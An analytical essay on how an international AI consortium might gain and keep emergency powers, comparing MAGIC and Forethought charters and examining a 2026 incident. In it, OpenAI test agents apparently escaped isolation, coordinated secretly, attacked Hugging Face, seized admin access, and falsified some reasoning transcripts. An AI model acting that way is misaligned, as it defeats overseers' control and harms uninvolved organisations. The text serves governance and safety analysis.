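# Emergency powers for an international AI consortium after a catastrophe

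## What an AI consortium is, and how an emergency could give it powers to govern

An international AI consortium is a proposed organisation of states that would jointly develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, usually with a ban on such development elsewhere. No such consortium exists. The people who design these proposals mostly want to stop companies and countries from racing each other towards systems that nobody can control, and they would do this by giving the consortium a monopoly. But a monopoly could leave the consortium with the only tools that can stop a disaster. In such an emergency, it may gain powers over governments and firms that nobody planned to give it, and it may keep them.

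Suppose a cyberattack disables hospitals and power grids in several countries, and national security agencies cannot work out how the attackers got in. The consortium's systems can find and repair the damage, and the consortium asks for access to every affected network, including those of private firms and non-member states. Ministers have hours to answer. Most would probably agree, but few would have time to settle exactly what access they were granting or how they could withdraw it.

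The strictest design comes from Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Only one highly secure facility in the world would be allowed to develop advanced AI, and member states would outlaw every other training run above a set amount of computing power. *Taking control* (2023) also recommends giving this body an exclusive mandate. The research organisation Forethought proposes a looser version in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States and eight other founding members would hire existing AI companies to do the work and would ban frontier training outside the project. Forethought tentatively considers its plan feasible, while Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside.

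Current political efforts are more modest. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), PYMNTS's summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. LaForge and Orr want mandatory testing, independent audits and shared incident reporting, none of which involves governments building frontier AI together.

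### Advice, products and orders

An emergency power is authority beyond a body's normal legal limits, justified by an exceptional threat. A consortium could do much of its work during the cyberattack without any authority. It could advise disconnecting certain controllers, or supply a patch for each hospital's own engineers to install. In a pandemic, it could supply a vaccine design for national laboratories to manufacture. It would need authority to order an organisation to give it access to a network or to shut down a data centre.

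A consortium governs only when it issues orders. In *International authority and the emergency problematique*, the political scientist Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) uses a definition by which an international organisation exercises political authority when it successfully claims the right to issue rules and orders. Those subject to them must recognise them as binding in principle, even when the rules go against their short-term interests.

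In practice, advice is not always easy to separate from the power to govern, because advice to the public can do a government considerable harm without its consent. In one of Kreuder-Sonnen's cases, the SARS outbreak of 2003, the World Health Organization recommended that travellers postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong. China objected fiercely, even though the recommendation was not binding.

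The other case is the euro crisis. From 2010, indebted states borrowed from emergency funds on terms negotiated with the "Troika" of the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Formally, these were loans with conditions attached, but Kreuder-Sonnen argues that no recipient government could realistically refuse the conditions. By 2015, they included a Troika review, and potentially a veto, of Greek economic legislation.

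The Troika looks like the closer analogy for a consortium that has the only patch. Such a consortium would not need a legal right to command anyone. It could offer the patch only to states that accepted permanent monitoring of their data centres, and a government whose hospitals had no power would probably agree. If a state turns down the patch and just goes without it, the consortium was supplying a product. But if the consortium withholds the patch because the state refused a further demand, such as monitoring, it is using the patch to give orders. Similarly, the consortium is providing a service when a grid operator invites its systems in and can remove them, but it has authority over the operator if it has a right of entry that the operator cannot refuse.

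### The claim in five steps

The claim under examination is that an emergency could turn a consortium into a body that governs, and that it would go on governing afterwards. It breaks down like this:

1. A catastrophe occurs.
2. Only the consortium can counter it.
3. Countering it requires authority over states, firms or networks.
4. States grant that authority or acquiesce in it.
5. The authority outlasts the threat.

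Each step can fail. The catastrophe, for example, could be a loss of control rather than a pandemic or a cyberattack. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole framework on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Emergency powers are worth considering only in the first case, because no grant of authority helps if nobody can regain control. The escaped system could also belong to the consortium. States would then have to give more power to the body that caused the disaster, which they might do if its staff were the only people who understood the system.

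A ban on rival development makes it more likely, but not certain, that only the consortium can respond. Hausenloy and colleagues would allow narrow AI models (systems for one kind of task) outside the facility. A security firm with a good narrow tool might manage the repair, and so might many engineers restoring servers from backups, though more slowly. In a real crisis, the consortium would probably claim that nobody else could do the job *in time*, and outsiders would struggle to check that.

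Even if that is true, the consortium may not need authority, since hospitals want their systems back and will install a patch without an order. Authority becomes necessary when one party's refusal to cooperate endangers everyone else. For example, an unpatched network might keep reinfecting its neighbours, or the owner of a data centre might refuse to switch off machines that host copies of an escaped system.

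States could then grant the authority in several ways. The founding treaty might contain a trigger, an event or finding that brings an emergency power into force. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal for a similar trigger, though for a different purpose. Once AI crosses defined capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and convene other countries to draft treaties. Someone still has to decide that AI has crossed the threshold, and whoever decides holds a good part of the power.

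A second, existing source of authority is Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council bind all member states in response to threats to the peace. The Council could use it to order states to open their networks to a consortium, even if the consortium's own charter gave it no right to access them. Kreuder-Sonnen counts Chapter VII among the few arrangements in international organisations that resemble an emergency constitution. Most organisations have no such arrangement, so he expects their emergency powers to arise informally, when the organisation acts and states go along with it.

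A consortium might last for decades, and a permanent power has to take hold only once, so the risk grows with each catastrophe. Once a catastrophe has happened, four steps remain before a power becomes permanent. If each has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 24 per cent. (The 70 per cent is invented, because nobody has data to support a real figure.) Over three such catastrophes, treated as independent, the chance of at least one lasting power is about 56 per cent. Treating them as independent probably understates the risk, since a power that states accepted in one crisis is easier to claim in the next. For example, the Security Council first legislated for every state in Resolution 1373, weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it cited no new legal mandate when it did so again in 2004 and 2014.

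### Mission creep and authority leaps

International organisations also gain power without any emergency. Scholars call this mission creep, in which an organisation widens its tasks in small steps that its members barely notice. Kreuder-Sonnen sets out two standard explanations. In the first, the organisation is an agent hired by states, and it exploits gaps in its contract and its greater knowledge of its own work. In the second, it is an expert bureaucracy that develops its own culture, and its staff come to define problems so that the solution is more work for the bureaucracy. A consortium could expand in this way too. It might publish safety tests for its own models, its members might adopt those tests as licensing rules for everyone else's, and it might later send inspectors to check that firms comply.

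Kreuder-Sonnen uses the term "authority leap" for something faster and more visible. In a crisis, an organisation takes on functions that its founding rules give to others or deny to everyone, restricts the rights of those who must obey it, and justifies both as necessary. His leading example is the European Central Bank. The EU treaties rather explicitly barred the Bank from acting as lender of last resort to governments, but in 2010 and 2012 it adopted bond-buying programmes that gave it this role in the eurozone. Jean-Claude Trichet, its president at the start of the crisis, openly called the step an "exceptional intervention". The programmes were meant to calm the markets, so secrecy would have defeated their purpose. Most eurozone governments, including Germany's, supported the Bank behind the scenes, so it had not escaped its members' control.

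That support matters for the design of a consortium, because in a leap the organisation and its most powerful members are in conflict with the states, firms and individuals who have to comply. Audits and budget controls held by member states would be a sensible defence against a secretariat escaping their control, but they are less suited to this conflict. Kreuder-Sonnen treats at least the implicit consent of the most powerful members as necessary for a leap. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. If the pattern carries over, that consortium would leap only in directions the United States could accept, and the members' oversight would give little protection to a country outside the founding group.

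Kreuder-Sonnen chose his three cases (the Security Council, the World Health Organization and the EU) to show that leaps happen in very different organisations. He notes that many cross-border crises produced no leap, and he does not settle why. His article therefore supports the claim that leaps are possible but does not show how often they occur. Applying it to a consortium is a further inference, because a consortium would differ from these organisations in ways that could make a leap more or less likely. Existing organisations depend on states' willingness to recognise their authority, while a consortium with the only remedy could make it very hard for states to refuse. But the founders of most older organisations never expected them to become powerful enough to need strong constraints, whereas founders of an AI consortium would have reason to expect this and to include such constraints.

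A consortium could also end up governing without an emergency. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a project that builds AGI first and quickly moves on to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. With that lead, the project might be able to disarm rivals and stop anyone from catching up, which would make it a de facto world government even though no one had granted it powers. Forethought calls the details speculative. In an emergency, a consortium would need a much smaller lead, since it would be enough to be the only one able to repair a power grid, and governments could still refuse to grant it powers.

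### What can happen to the power afterwards

Whether the authority outlasts the threat depends on a struggle between those who gained from it and those who lost. An emergency power may become a normal one, which is called a ratchet, or be withdrawn or restricted after people contest it, which is called rollback. Both can happen in the same organisation. In *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, a summary of his later book published by E-International Relations, Kreuder-Sonnen writes that the Security Council kept its new practice of legislating for all states but, after years of legal and political pressure, accepted limits on its blacklists of terror suspects.

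Lawmakers can try to settle in advance whether a power will end. A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. A default rule determines whether a power lapses or continues if no decision is made.

British income tax is a familiar example of all of this. William Pitt the Younger introduced it in 1799 to pay for war with France. It ended with the peace of 1802 and returned when fighting resumed in 1803. The *Income Tax Act 1805*, in the Irish Statute Book, has a sunset clause under which the tax would run for the duration of the war and until the 6 April after the ratification of a peace treaty, "and no longer". The rollback came in 1816, a year after Waterloo, when Parliament defeated the chancellor and repealed the tax to loud applause, according to Tax Journal's *a brief history of budgets*.

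In 1842 Sir Robert Peel brought income tax back in peacetime, again as a temporary measure. This was a slow ratchet, in which the wartime power ended but left a precedent that Peel could use. Income tax now makes up about a third of government revenue, according to Tax Adviser.

Britain's income tax is still legally temporary. It expires every 5 April, and Parliament has to reapply it through an annual Finance Bill, with a grace period that allows collection to continue while the bill goes through. Parliament keeps renewing the tax because the state has come to depend on the money. A consortium's right of access to power grids could also keep being renewed, even if it were set to expire, if grid operators came to rely on the consortium's systems for ordinary maintenance.

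## What the proposed charters say about emergencies

A founding treaty could settle in advance who declares an emergency, how long the resulting powers last and who can end them, but the two proposals closest to a charter do not. The proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) includes a switch for halting AI but does not fully settle who would control it. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" has detailed voting rules but no article on emergencies, so members would have to adapt its ordinary clauses.

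These gaps matter because they leave room for the informal emergency powers that Kreuder-Sonnen expects. The designers don't deserve much blame for them, though. Hausenloy and colleagues offer MAGIC as one possible scenario, and William MacAskill, who wrote the Forethought plan, is sure that many of his specifics are wrong.

### MAGIC's kill switch

Hausenloy and colleagues would cap training outside MAGIC at 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that go into training a model. *Taking control*, a companion report by Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three designers, puts this at around the size of ChatGPT. Member states would do most of the policing by ordering cloud providers to block larger runs, verifying each other's compliance, and no longer selling advanced chips to states that stay outside or cheat.

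As proposed, MAGIC is badly placed to fight a cyberattack. Its sensitive systems would have no connection to outside networks, and staff would vet their research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. Its first products would probably be narrow scientific tools, for example in medicine, and MAGIC would release them only after checking that they posed no safety risk. MAGIC could release a vaccine design under those rules. Repairing a power grid during an attack would be harder, because somebody might have to connect MAGIC's systems to the grid, giving up the isolation meant to keep the facility safe. The paper has no procedure for allowing this or for closing the connection afterwards.

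*Taking control* adds the emergency system, or "kill switch". Government monitors would watch for danger and alert MAGIC and other officials. Regulators would then stop a training run or withdraw a model already in public use. Miotti also wants regular drills. In one example, officials imagine that users have found a way to commit dangerous cyberattacks with ChatGPT, and they work with OpenAI to take the chatbot offline for a few minutes.

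These are all powers to stop AI. They would help if the catastrophe were an AI system out of control, at least while it still ran on machines that somebody could reach, but not against a natural pandemic. Neither text lets MAGIC send its own systems into a crisis or order a hospital to accept them. It is also unclear who would shut down MAGIC. The drills involve companies and cloud providers, while the decision to stop unsafe work inside the facility appears to rest with MAGIC.

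The report's passages differ on who declares the emergency. One allows "world leaders" to halt AI, and another allows "regulators", who may be national or international. Miotti expects one country to build a national version first, in which a small government team would activate the protocol once risks passed a predetermined level. These people could easily disagree. French regulators, for example, might judge an American model dangerous when the US government considered it safe. The report does not explain whether France could then shut the model down for everyone or only in France.

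No halt has a time limit, and nobody has the job of ending one. Other parts of the report suggest what might happen by default. Miotti would require developers to show that a powerful system is safe before building it. If the same rule applied after a halt, the halt would continue until the developer had shown this, and Miotti admits that experts do not know how to do so. A halt that officials meant to last an afternoon could therefore last for years. That may be right for a system that can escape human control, but it would be a serious drawback if the alarm were false.

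The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would instead make states responsible for responding to emergencies. Each state would write and test its own emergency plans, join a hotline between leaders, and report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council. An international agency would come later, if states could agree on one.

That agency's strongest power in an emergency would be its routine power under the treaty to adjust the compute threshold. The treaty bans developing, possessing or using systems above the threshold, so by lowering it the agency could outlaw systems that millions of people already use, without anyone declaring an emergency. A yearly conference of member states would also review the threshold, but the treaty has no rule for what happens if the conference and the agency disagree. A state that objected could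 withdraw, but it would stay bound for six months after giving notice.

Miotti has since moved away from a central body. *A Narrow Path*, a later plan that he co-wrote, starts with national measures to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years and leaves international institutions to the next phase. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critical response, notes that the plan gives independent national regulators the power to shut down training runs and whole projects. As a stopgap, the plan apparently relies on developers and cloud providers to switch off a dangerous model themselves. One reader who commented on the plan worried that these companies would hesitate because a shutdown would cost them money, and suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. This would give companies a reason to contest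 a halt, which the MAGIC papers don't give anyone.

By September 2026, Miotti was campaigning for an outright ban on superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, written for the British broadcaster LBC, he calls for a coalition of strong countries that would prohibit superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it. He adds that this "does not mean a global regulator". His two co-authors on MAGIC may not agree. Under such a ban, nobody would build a superintelligent system, so no consortium would hold the world's only one. The coalition would still need something like emergency powers to deal with a country that broke the ban, but those powers would belong to governments from the start.

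### Using Intelsat for AGI in an emergency

MacAskill models his plan on Intelsat. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that countries founded Intelsat to establish and own a global satellite communications system. The nine founders of MacAskill's project would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries important for making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries and large companies could buy in later. Members would need the project's approval and oversight to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit.

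In the forum copy of *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) writes that he has become more hesitant about any such project. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI will speed up its own development less dramatically than he had feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems do what people want.

Countries that stay outside the project can still be "in good standing" if they keep to the training limit and do not attack members. They receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, and promises about how members will use AI. Countries that are not in good standing lose all AI-related trade.

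The project takes ordinary decisions by a simple majority of votes, and members hold votes in proportion to their equity (ownership share). The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix lists nine kinds of major decision that need a two-thirds majority. Of these, the most relevant to an emergency are when to deploy a model, whether a non-member is in good standing, how to enforce the project's agreements, and whether to amend the treaty.

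In the earlier example of a cyberattack on hospitals and power grids, the project would first have to deploy a suitable model, which is a major decision. It would then need access to members' networks. No clause gives it a right to that access, but members promise to abide by the project's "other agreements", and the treaty doesn't limit what those agreements may cover. The project could therefore adopt one that opens members' networks to its systems, which is about as close as the charter comes to a general emergency power. Adopting the agreement is not on the list of major decisions, so a simple majority might be enough, and the United States would have that alone. Enforcing it would take two-thirds of the votes.

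A non-member that refused to open its networks would be harder to compel. The project could vote that the country was no longer in good standing and cut it off from AI-related trade. The draft treaty's only grounds for this are unauthorised training and cyberattacks or other aggression against members, so refusing access would not strictly qualify. But members might argue that knowingly letting infected networks keep attacking neighbouring countries is a kind of aggression. Two-thirds of the votes would decide the matter, and the treaty provides no court where the country could appeal.

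The country may lose more than trade, because the benefits of good standing include a promise not to use AI to violate national sovereignty. In MacAskill's main text, this promise covers only countries in good standing. The draft treaty's wording protects "any country's" sovereignty, but still lists the promise among the benefits reserved for countries in good standing. If the promise protects every country, the project could not force its way into a network. If it protects only those in good standing, a country that refused to cooperate in an emergency could lose both its trade and its protection from the project's systems in the same vote.

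The United States might be able to use some of the other clauses alone. The project can change the 10²⁷ threshold, and because this is not a listed major decision either, the US could apparently lower it alone and bring many more training runs under the project's control. It is less clear whether the US could withdraw a model alone, because the list includes "when to deploy a model", which may or may not cover taking the model down again.

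### Who could start an emergency measure, and who could end it

The US would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent is for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 per cent is for sale. If every share counts, the US cannot pass a major decision alone, because it is 14.7 percentage points short of the required two-thirds. The support of all eight other founders would bring it to 67 per cent, just enough to pass. If one founder with an average holding of 1.9 per cent dissented, the US would need votes from non-founders.

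The other members together hold at most 48 per cent of the votes, so nothing can pass without the United States. The US can therefore stop the project from gaining an emergency power. It also has a reverse veto, the ability to keep a measure in force by blocking the decision that would end it, even if every other member wants it ended. The charter does not make clear whether ending a measure is a major decision, but the US could block it even if a simple majority were enough, because the other members fall short of that too.

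The reverse veto works only on a measure with no end date. If the members adopted a measure with an end date, the US would need other members' votes to reach the two-thirds majority required to renew it. The charter does not require or prohibit end dates.

Companies can buy shares but get no votes, and MacAskill does not explain whether their shares still count towards the total in a vote. If they don't, and companies buy the whole 23 per cent for sale, the US holds 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 per cent of the vote, and can pass any two-thirds decision alone. The US would lose this power if other countries bought more than one of those 23 percentage points, because 52 is exactly two-thirds of 78.

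The US might even have this power from the start. MacAskill proposes selling the 23 per cent in stages, so if unsold shares carry no votes, the votes on the first day would also total 77.

It is also unclear whether the 10 per cent of equity for countries in good standing would carry votes. Votes follow equity, but the project's board consists only of countries that have made more than 1 per cent of the investment, and countries in good standing would receive their shares without investing. If they have no votes, the American share of the vote rises further.

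| Case | Voting total | US share | Can the US pass a two-thirds decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity counts | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Companies hold half of the shares for sale, without votes | 88.5 | 58.8% | No |
| Companies hold all of the shares for sale, or nobody has bought any | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| The same, and countries in good standing have no votes | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

MacAskill's main text guards against this by also requiring at least two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision. That means six of the nine, so the US would need five others to agree however many shares it held. The draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission is probably an oversight, since MacAskill presents the draft as a more detailed version of his proposal, but the treaty is the document countries would sign.

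The founders' rule is also better at preventing new emergency powers than at ending existing ones. If ending a measure is a major decision, any four founders can block it. Four average founders other than the US, who together would hold about 7.5 per cent of the equity, could keep a measure in force even if everyone else wanted to end it.

### Kill switches, divided weights and the interim term

MacAskill would also put half of the project's data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches that the leaders of all nine founding countries could use to stop the project. He designed these measures to stop the US from seizing the data centres after the project has built AGI. It is unclear whether one leader could act alone, and whether a switch could shut down data centres in other countries.

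A founder could, in theory, use its switch to end an emergency power that had gone on too long. But if hospitals and power grids had come to depend on the project's systems, switching them off would harm the founder's own country too. Governments might accept that harm to prevent an American takeover, but they would be much less likely to accept it to end a right of access that was no longer needed. And if one leader can act alone, a single government could also switch off the only remedy for the crisis while it was still going on.

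Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* acknowledges, in a footnote to the newsletter copy, that the US may never agree to the switches. It offers a milder version in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's chips and could destroy its share if it thought others were breaking the agreement. That would weaken the project without stopping it, since the US would keep its own chips.

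The other physical safeguard protects model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. MacAskill would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, if technically feasible, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. He suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a mathematical method for splitting a secret such as an encryption key. For a six-of-nine rule, the key is the point where a degree-five polynomial curve crosses the vertical axis, and each founder receives a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and so reveal the key, while five leave every possible key equally likely.

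This gives the founders the most control before a model starts running. Once a model is in use in a power grid, the project has already decrypted it, so founders who changed their minds could not stop it by withholding their parts. They could if the project had to ask for the parts again every few months, but MacAskill does not propose this. His draft treaty includes neither the kill switches nor the divided weights.

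The charter's one deadline applies to the treaty as a whole. MacAskill calls the treaty an interim arrangement, and members are to make "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. The draft has no rule for appointing the committee, so this may be another decision made by simple majority, which would let the US choose the committee's members.

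This looks like a sunset clause, but the treaty does not specify what happens if members fail to agree on a replacement for the interim arrangement. If the arrangement continues by default, the US could prolong it, along with any emergency powers under it, by rejecting every replacement. If it lapses, the ban on outside training may lapse too, and members might accept a bad permanent treaty to avoid that.

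Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, answers some of these questions for a project under the US government alone. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over decisions such as training a new model. For urgent warnings, she points to a US intelligence channel that in its first year cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Her proposal makes clear who can call a pause, but the pause, like MAGIC's kill switch, is a power to stop AI rather than to use it.

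*Article III* of another draft AI treaty comes closer to a rule for when changes end. After an initial period, certain changes stay in effect only if the new agency's Executive Council approves them. The council tries to reach a consensus and votes if it has none after 24 hours. The changes then need a majority of those voting, so a tie would end them.

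## Whether only one body could counter a rogue AI, a cyberattack or a pandemic

A consortium would gain little power from an emergency that somebody else could handle just as well. The claim therefore depends heavily on its second step, that only the consortium can counter the catastrophe, and on its third, that countering it takes authority over states, firms or networks. No consortium exists to test these steps on, but AI agents broke into several organisations' systems in 2026, and one attack in July left a detailed record of who could do what. The victim could defend itself with AI that anyone can download, but only the agents' developer could establish whose they were and switch them off, which took it about a week.

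### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents, so they could carry out long series of actions on a computer without a person approving each one. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet, but they gained access and attacked Hugging Face, which runs the leading online library of AI models and datasets, for three days. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems entirely on their own.

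OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) adds an account of OpenAI's rather awkward first contact with Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet |
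| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and then resumes its tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
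| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to start stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the alarm came from a monitoring system that uses language models to separate real warnings from the daily noise. Staff then closed the weaknesses the agents had exploited, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When Hugging Face published the disclosure, it still did not know which model the agents ran on.

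OpenAI had the means to notice the problem much earlier. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the other team had seen in May. The company also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning as it works, but had not turned them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, relays a New York Times report that employees had warned managers about inadequate monitoring months earlier and were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Better AI would not have removed that schedule pressure.

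It is harder to judge how much credit Hugging Face deserves for stopping the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports that a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, including every agent the investigators had identified as a central coordinator of the attack. METR does not know why they stopped. When Hugging Face cut off access the next day, the attack was already weaker than it had been on the 11th. Hugging Face might have stopped the stronger attack too, but this case does not prove that it would have.

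Hugging Face could also protect only itself. From 13 to 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster, where no outside defender could have stopped them. OpenAI could stop them by ending the test runs, which required control of the machines but no advanced AI.

If one of a consortium's own systems escaped, the consortium would be in OpenAI's position. Only it could trace the system through its internal records and stop it at the source, but it would need no emergency power to do this inside its own facility. If the consortium failed to notice the escape, or noticed and wanted to carry on, somebody else would need authority over it, which is the reverse of the situation in the claim. MacAskill's kill switches might serve this purpose.

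### How much outsiders could find out

METR's investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. A few agents refused, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 already active on the board around the start of the attack quickly joined in, even though their written reasoning showed that they recognised the activity as outside their task.

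METR found that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the test would be graded. Early press accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but the agents had already worked out how to produce them. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated grader to check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

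A defender would want to know the agents' motive during the attack, because it suggests which files they will go after next. Hugging Face had no way of knowing it, because the evidence was in records of the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI held. Those records were not completely reliable, since agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined.

The investigation depended heavily on OpenAI. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. Its safeguards and its response to the incident were out of scope, so METR could explain what the agents did but not whether OpenAI handled the incident well. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators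 in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

The three investigators had far too many records to read themselves, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models whose agents took part in the incident. Today, investigators who were uneasy about this could ask one of OpenAI's competitors for a model to check the results. Under a consortium, they would have to investigate the consortium with its own AI or use a much weaker model.

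### What governments knew and could do

Governments played little visible part in the July response. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking only after the FBI had received word of the breach. Nothing public suggests that the FBI identified the source or helped to stop the agents. After OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would continue with its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

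OpenAI probably had no duty under AI law to report the attack to public authorities. Covino and colleagues point out that no federal rule requires American developers to report incidents involving internal models. California, Illinois and New York have passed reporting laws, but the attack probably fell below their thresholds, and even for an incident that met them, authorities would have received little more than a summary. Governments still rely mostly on what companies choose to tell them.

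Australia had to wait longer. By Görgen's account, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, the country's public health system, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government through a public mailbox on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the access. Days later, OpenAI published its reporting protocol and a list of incidents that omitted the Medicare case. Görgen is a sharp critic of industry self-regulation, but the dates are damaging even without his commentary. A government cannot decide whether to grant emergency powers during an incident that nobody has told it about.

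Outsiders can sometimes find these incidents, although the developer holds most of the evidence. In the middle of the year, OpenAI's agents also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI missed the intrusions, but researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered them. A consortium that kept its work secret would leave laboratories like Transluce with less evidence to work with.

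The weaker a government's own capacity, the more it has to rely on whoever holds the AI. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect American power grids and other essential services, is losing resources and has a smaller role than before. Former officials fear that it can no longer help utilities and banks prepare for attacks that use AI. Governments could fund such agencies better and strengthen duties to report incidents without a consortium, because neither depends on who develops frontier AI.

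### If the system no longer runs on its developer's machines

The July attack did not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of a loss of control, because OpenAI could regain control by ending its own test runs. A developer could not regain control this way if copies of its system were running on other people's computers in several countries.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* sets out three levels of response to a hostile AI system. At the mildest level, responders monitor more closely, isolate particular machines and deploy "countermeasure AI" against the escaped system. At the second level, they coordinate with other countries to shut down networks and deny the system computing power. As a last resort, they shut down power grids and factories, accepting catastrophic side effects because the alternative is worse.

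This ordering weakens the claim. A consortium's superior AI would contribute most at the mildest level, where responders need the least authority. At the higher levels, they need a great deal of authority but not superior AI. For example, grid operators already know how to turn off the power. In most countries a government would give the order, and it is not obvious why a consortium should do so instead. If copies of the system were running abroad, the order would also have to take effect there. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that this would require either coordination or violations of other nations' sovereignty.

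Superior AI could still matter a great deal at the end of a shutdown. Responders have to eliminate the rogue AI before anyone restores the networks, or it may start spreading again. It might have left dormant copies of itself on ordinary devices, and finding them could take AI about as capable as the one that hid them. If the consortium alone had such AI, governments would have to ask it whether they could safely turn the power back on. As long as they believed its warnings, the consortium would in practice decide when the emergency was over, even if it had not ordered the shutdown and had no legal power to prolong it.

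People could lose control of AI even without a hostile system, if many AI systems interacted faster than people could supervise them, for instance by competing for electricity or money. For such accidents, the same framework recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. A stock exchange doesn't need the best traders to halt trading, and since it wrote the rule beforehand, it doesn't need a new power during a crash.

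OpenAI has since adopted a small-scale version of this idea. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A confused or divided team therefore cannot let the activity continue just by failing to decide. OpenAI can impose this rule because it owns the machines and employs the staff. A consortium would need legal authority to apply the same rule to somebody else's data centre, but it would not need any special AI.

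### Cyberattacks, and why the leads are short

Hugging Face needed capable AI to investigate the July attack, but it did not need the best. Its staff first tried frontier models through commercial services, but the work required submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safety filters blocked these because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. They also kept the attackers' data, including stolen credentials, on their own machines.

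This work was mostly investigation, so it doesn't show that an open-weight model could have stopped the agents at the height of the attack. Still, the best-known victim of a frontier AI system got useful help from a downloadable Chinese model after the leading commercial services had refused to help. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defenders under attack need wide access to nearly frontier-level tools within hours or even minutes. His company promotes open models and so has an interest in this view, but its own experience supports him.

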